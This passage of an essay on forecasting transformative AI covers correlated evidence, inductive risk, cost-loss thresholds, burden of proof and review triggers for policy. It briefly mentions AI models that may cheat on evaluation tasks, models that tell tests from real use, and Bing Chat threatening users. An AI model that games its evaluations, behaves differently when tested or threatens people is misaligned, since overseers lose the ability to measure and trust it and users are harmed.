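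The commentator Hanania makes this distinction from the sceptical side in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly correct, and says this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. It is less puzzling than he suggests, since most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But he is right that a good record of predicting AI's improvement does not automatically carry over to predicting its economic effects. The revenue figures count somewhat against him, because they measure what customers pay for, and even enthusiasts underestimated them.

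Long forecasting horizons are another obstacle. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. That is impressive, but 2047 is much further away than 300 days. The result is more relevant to the claim that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, about 390 days away, but most of the questions on which superforecasters proved themselves had more precedents.

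So far, forecasters who disagree about the long run have differed little in their accuracy on short-run questions. In Epoch AI's survey, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. These results mean that nobody can yet use short-run scores to choose between long-run forecasts, but they do not show that those forecasts are equally good.

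More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts in the field 9 per cent. If he has, the experts will have a clearly better Brier score, 0.83 against the superforecasters' 0.98, though on a single question. If he hasn't, both groups will look very accurate, with scores of 0.0001 for the superforecasters and 0.0081 for the experts.

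## Combining the evidence and deciding whether it is enough

A government or company that has to decide this year can't wait to learn which long-run forecasters are right. It can combine the available measurements, models and expert opinions into a rough probability, and then ask whether that probability is high enough to justify a particular action. People often get the first step wrong by counting the same evidence several times.

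### Methods that share their evidence

Sarma and colleagues point out that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They call these methods independent and say the agreement strengthens the signal. They rate the shift as a highly robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. The shift also appears under different definitions, with the dates for HLMI and FAOL moving 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But both figures come from the same surveys, so the second adds little evidence to the first.

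Surveys, prediction markets and models are not very independent of one another. Researchers who answer surveys see the same benchmark results as the traders on prediction markets, and the traders can read the surveys. Modellers choose many of their inputs by judgement, and they know what everyone else is forecasting. If the release of ChatGPT moved all three towards earlier dates, their agreement largely reflects that one event. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They also want models with different structures, to test whether the convergence reflects a real signal or shared blind spots.

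The forecasts of November 2026 show how easy it is to double count evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to move its dates, and was one reason Dwarkesh Patel moved his. Counting the assessment and the two revisions as three pieces of evidence counts much of the assessment three times. Likewise, ten sceptical articles that all argue for late dates by citing the small effect on GDP and the slow spread of electricity provide little more evidence than one.

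Language models may become another shared source of opinions. Sarma and colleagues used GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus for most of their drafting, and directed and checked the work themselves. Forecasters who consult models trained on much the same text may absorb the same opinions.

### How much five agreeing signals are worth

Suppose that *n* signals are equally informative and normally distributed, and that any two of them have correlation *r*. This has to be the correlation between their errors. Two good thermometers agree because both respond to the temperature, and that agreement is no reason to discount them. If each signal has variance σ², the average of all *n* has variance σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*, while an average of *m* independent signals has variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the formula that the last section applied to forecasters' errors:

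effective number of signals = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 4 on an early date and then sees five signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the signals were independent, the combined ratio would be 2^5, or 32, and the odds would become 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. If the correlation between the signals is 0.6, they count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent signals. The combined ratio is only about 2.8, and the probability rises from 20 to 41 per cent.

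| Correlation between the signals' errors | Effective number of signals | Probability of an early date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

More signals of the same kind hardly help. At a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of signals never exceeds 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, so even a thousand agreeing signals would raise the probability only from 41 to 44 per cent. One signal of the same strength from an unrelated source would raise it to 58 per cent.

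Nobody knows the right correlation for AI forecasts. Researchers could estimate it for short-run questions by checking how often surveys, markets and models are wrong in the same direction, but the result might not apply to transformative AI. Real evidence is also more clustered than the formula assumes. In practice it may be easier to trace each item to its source, put everything that depends on METR's tasks into one group, and give the group a single likelihood ratio. Company revenue would go in another group because it hardly depends on how METR timed its testers.

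### Inductive risk

Suppose the forecaster has done all this and arrived at 41 per cent. Whether that is enough depends on what the forecaster means to do with it. The philosopher Rudner (1953) made a similar argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one have to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously put the question that way.

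Carl Hempel later named this chance of error "inductive risk". Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found that scientists face it well before the final verdict, when they choose methods and when they describe and interpret data. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some unexposed animals get cancer too, so researchers must decide how large a difference between the groups counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives (harmless chemicals that appear dangerous) but more false negatives (dangerous ones that appear harmless), and a laxer standard does the reverse. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors.

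AI evaluators make similar choices. METR's reviewers sometimes can't tell whether a model solved a task or cheated. Counting the attempt as a success may exaggerate what AI can do, and counting it as a failure may hide a dangerous ability, but readers see only the resulting time horizon.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and that other people can decide what to do with the probabilities. Rudner had already answered this kind of objection by saying that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Douglas adds that public decision-makers never see the risks scientists take at earlier stages, and so can't weigh them. But Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (2021) that Jeffrey's objection still stands, and so does Isaac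 Levi's. Levi objected that the argument from inductive risk confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act.

Jeffrey's division of labour seems right for the last step of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10 per cent chance but reports 20 because the stakes are high. A minister who has already allowed for the stakes, and decided to act at anything above 15 per cent, will then act by mistake because the stakes have been counted twice. Douglas's argument is stronger for the earlier steps, where the remedy is for forecasters to publish their doubtful choices and show how the answer changes under different ones.

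### The cost of acting and the loss avoided

Meteorologists have a simple rule for choosing the threshold. Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not the bad event happens. Without it, the event has probability *p* and causes a loss *L*, which the precaution would prevent entirely. Acting costs *C*, and not acting costs *p* × *L* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when

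*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a government could spend $50 million now on a retraining programme for office workers. If AI that can do most office work arrives by 2032 and the programme isn't ready, the country will lose an extra $1 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of such AI arriving by then is above a threshold of 50 / 1,000, or 5 per cent. If the programme would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. If it would prevent the whole loss, and $30 million of the spending would be worthwhile even without such AI, the real cost is $20 million and the threshold falls to 2 per cent.

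Now suppose the government is also considering a licensing law that would cost $4 billion and prevent a loss of $10 billion, so its threshold is 40 per cent. A forecaster who gives the event a 20 per cent chance should support the programme and oppose the law. If Ann and Ben, whose forecasts for the milestone were 60 and 10 per cent, were forecasting this event, they would both support the programme at any threshold below 10 per cent. They would disagree only about measures with thresholds between their two forecasts, so they could agree on many decisions despite their different forecasts.

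Applying the rule requires an estimate of what the action would change. A forecast that some harm has a 20 per cent chance of happening doesn't show whether a given law would reduce that chance to 15 per cent or leave it at 20. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason decision-makers use forecasts so little, and they recommend conditional questions, such as how the expected dates would change under a different investment policy.

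The harm done by preparing too much or too little can be as hard to estimate as a probability. People who want to plan for early dates often argue that preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues reply that too much precaution also does real harm that is easy to overlook. Compliance costs favour large companies over new ones, rules can hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument for early preparation would justify almost any spending on safety. Sarma and colleagues therefore favour investments that are useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Such investments have a low real cost, so under the rule even a low probability justifies them.

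### Who has to prove what

How much evidence a person needs depends on both the threshold and the prior. The evidence must supply a likelihood ratio equal to the odds at the threshold divided by the prior odds. Someone with a prior of one in a thousand needs a ratio of about 53 to reach the 5 per cent threshold and 666 to reach the 40 per cent one. Someone with a prior of 20 per cent needs no further evidence to support the retraining programme. The maxim "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" accounts for the prior but not for the consequences of being wrong.

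Karnofsky suggests that when a claim seems "too wild", there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain what sets the company apart from a vast number of other startups. The claim that this is the most important century looks improbable when we count centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 of them, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior is between one in a thousand and one in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below one in ten million. In that case, even a 15 per cent forecast would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly two million.

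He answers that anyone who expects civilisation to last billions of years must also think that we live near its very beginning, which is already an unusual time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years. The chance that it happens in any given century of that period is then, on average, one in a thousand. This makes the burden of proof far lighter but doesn't remove it, and he thinks the recent growth of science and the economy lightens it further.

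Karnofsky also answers the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. An Open Philanthropy review found that the main period of excessive optimism about human-level AI was 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. One early episode of hype is a weak reason to dismiss careful forecasts made half a century later.

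These arguments work well against a prior close to zero for the whole century, but they give much less support to a forecast of 2027. In 2021 Karnofsky himself put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at only somewhat more than 10 per cent. People who now expect a superhuman AI researcher next year need recent and specific evidence, and most of what they have comes from AI companies.

### The case against using the probabilities

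In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability.

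Car insurers estimate risk from past cases, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact far larger than any they have seen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls with size. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI, so they rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

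A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to identify the better one reliably by Brier score. They also doubt that averaging many forecasts helps, since the forecasters may share the same biases.

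When the possible loss is enormous, the threshold rule can justify drastic action on a very small probability. If extinction counts as an unlimited loss, the threshold *C* / *L* is zero, and any probability above zero justifies any cost. This reasoning has been compared to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe. The threshold rule is then the wrong tool, because its answer no longer depends on the evidence.

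In reply to the essay, one reader asked whether uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast, but gives no probability for it. It recommends policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader thought that they should also be helpful if the risk is high. Another common reply is that a decision implies a judgement about the probability even when no number is given. A government that refuses to spend $50 million to avoid a loss of $1 billion has acted as if the chance of that loss were below 5 per cent. If it only calls the chance "negligible", nobody can check what it meant.

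Defenders of forecasting also point to events that had seemed hard to quantify. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34 per cent chance. Two weeks before the invasion they gave it 70 per cent, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. This is a good result, but people forecasting a war have many precedents to draw on, which people forecasting human extinction do not.

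Much of the criticism does not apply to the milestones in this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a record on them, and they set a lower standard of justification for preparing for economic disruption than for restricting development. Probabilities in the middle of the scale are also much easier to check. A hundred resolved questions are enough to show whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen 40 per cent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about definitions still matter here. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and they agreed with that figure, but the question only required AI to do well in graduate exams.

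Their objection is strongest when someone uses the difference between a 1 per cent and a 0.01 per cent risk to justify an expensive restriction. It is weak when the forecast is 20 to 60 per cent and a cheap precaution needs a probability of only 5 per cent to be justified. Transformative AI falls between these cases because its early stages leave a record that people can check, but its later effects on society do not.

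### Evidence that arrives too late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

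The report is an example of the delay. It appeared in February 2026 and drew on evidence up to December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the time the LEAP panel finished its spring survey, METR had measured a time horizon of just over three hours at an 80 per cent success rate. If "reliably" means about 80 per cent, the report's figure was too low by a factor of six within about half a year. Testing has also become harder, because more models can now distinguish tests from real use.

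Whether to wait depends on how much of the loss a late response could still prevent. In the retraining example, if the event has a 10 per cent chance, acting now costs $50 million and never acting costs $100 million on average. The government could instead wait for an unmistakable sign and pay for the programme only then. If the late programme would still prevent 80 per cent of the loss, waiting costs 0.1 × (50 + 200), or $25 million on average, the lowest of the three. If it would prevent only 30 per cent, waiting costs $75 million on average and acting now is better. Sarma and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance and retraining capacity take years of legislation and administration to build, which makes the second case more realistic if change is fast.

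In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that setting the standard of evidence too high can prevent the evidence from appearing. They consider the existing record biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure, and unprecedented failures leave no data until they happen, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

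Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what food makers may use. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must document, much like requirements for nutrition labels. Poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence. The paper lists 15 aims for process rules, including a register of the most advanced systems, risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of incidents. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions it compared fully required independent risk assessments.

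A lack of evidence of harm is reassuring only if somebody would probably have found the evidence, which is a reason to require companies to report incidents. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI company has had a serious incident this year, and the public has heard of none. If the law requires reporting and 90 per cent of incidents come to light, the silence lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If reporting is voluntary and only 10 per cent come to light, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent.

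Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The comparison shows that a company can demand more proof in bad faith, and they are right to complain that one such call did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. But the people who warned about tobacco in the 1960s could study smokers who were already ill, while much of the argument about AI concerns systems that do not exist yet. Casper and colleagues also call the main downside of registration, some unnecessary paperwork, practically negligible. Small companies may disagree, but the burden is still far lighter than that of a ban, so the evidence threshold for process rules should be low too.

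### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is an observation that people agree beforehand will make them reconsider a plan. It lets a government postpone an expensive measure without leaving the delay open-ended, and it makes it harder for either side to dismiss the observation afterwards as irrelevant. For example, Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems show they can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

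Neither trigger is meant to set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests that its critics expected to last, and no single result changed policy dramatically. A threshold is hard to specify years ahead, and people dispute its significance when AI reaches it. A compulsory review is a reasonable compromise because it does little harm if the trigger is poorly chosen.

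As of December 2026, whether AI has met the trigger for software projects depends on how the trigger is worded. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week at a 50 per cent success rate. If METR's curve has the same shape as in 2025 and holds for longer tasks, the model should complete about 36 per cent of two-week tasks and 28 per cent of three-week tasks. A trigger that requires one demonstration has therefore probably been within reach for some months. AI has not met a trigger that requires an even chance of success on two-week tasks, but at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months it would do so around March 2027. If the trigger required an 80 per cent success rate, AI would meet it near the end of 2027. OpenAI's data from real work are less favourable, because more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of only four to eight hours needed some human help.

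Outsiders can check this trigger only for models that companies sell, not for those they keep private. Checking it also takes money and a supply of long projects that the model has not seen.

**AI research.** On the published figures, this trigger has not yet been met, but it is close. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will pass 50 per cent around February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it passed 50 per cent in October. METR's interviews with Anthropic's staff that autumn are evidence against the October date, because Claude still seldom worked on its own. Even a figure above 50 per cent would cover only one company, and work that Claude "led" under human supervision may not count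 as "substantially automated".

Only the companies have the data to settle the matter, and Sarma and colleagues note that each may be reluctant to share first. They suggest a common format and a trusted group to receive the results. A reporting duty, which Casper and colleagues favour, would achieve much the same. Without such a duty, a government that adopted this trigger might not know that it had been reached.

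Both triggers would work better with more detail. The wording below is illustrative.

| | Software projects | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | One AI system completes at least 10 of 20 unpublished projects without human help. Each takes a professional at least two weeks. | AI does more than half of a random sample of research tasks, weighted by the hours people would need, with no more than a final human check, at two leading companies. |
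| Who checks | An evaluator with no financial ties to developers | Evaluators with access inside the companies |
| How often | Every three months | Every three months |
| If the evidence is missing | The review goes ahead | The review goes ahead |
| What follows | Within 60 days, planners review every plan that assumes AGI after 2035 | The same |

The fourth row removes a company's incentive to delay a review by withholding data.

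The pass mark of 10 is a choice about inductive risk. A system with a true success rate of 30 per cent would reach it about 5 per cent of the time, which would be a false alarm if planners care about systems that usually succeed. A system with a true rate of 70 per cent would fall short about 2 per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 7, planners would almost never miss the stronger system, but the weaker one would trigger the review 39 per cent of the time. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm leads only to a few meetings. Using 40 projects and a pass mark of 20 reduces both errors to below 1 per cent but roughly doubles the cost of the test.

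A trigger also has to come early enough to leave people time to act. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, a trigger set at AI completing two-week projects 80 per cent of the time could come after the event it was meant to warn of. A planner who gives that forecast even a 10 per cent chance should use the looser wording and hold the first review now.
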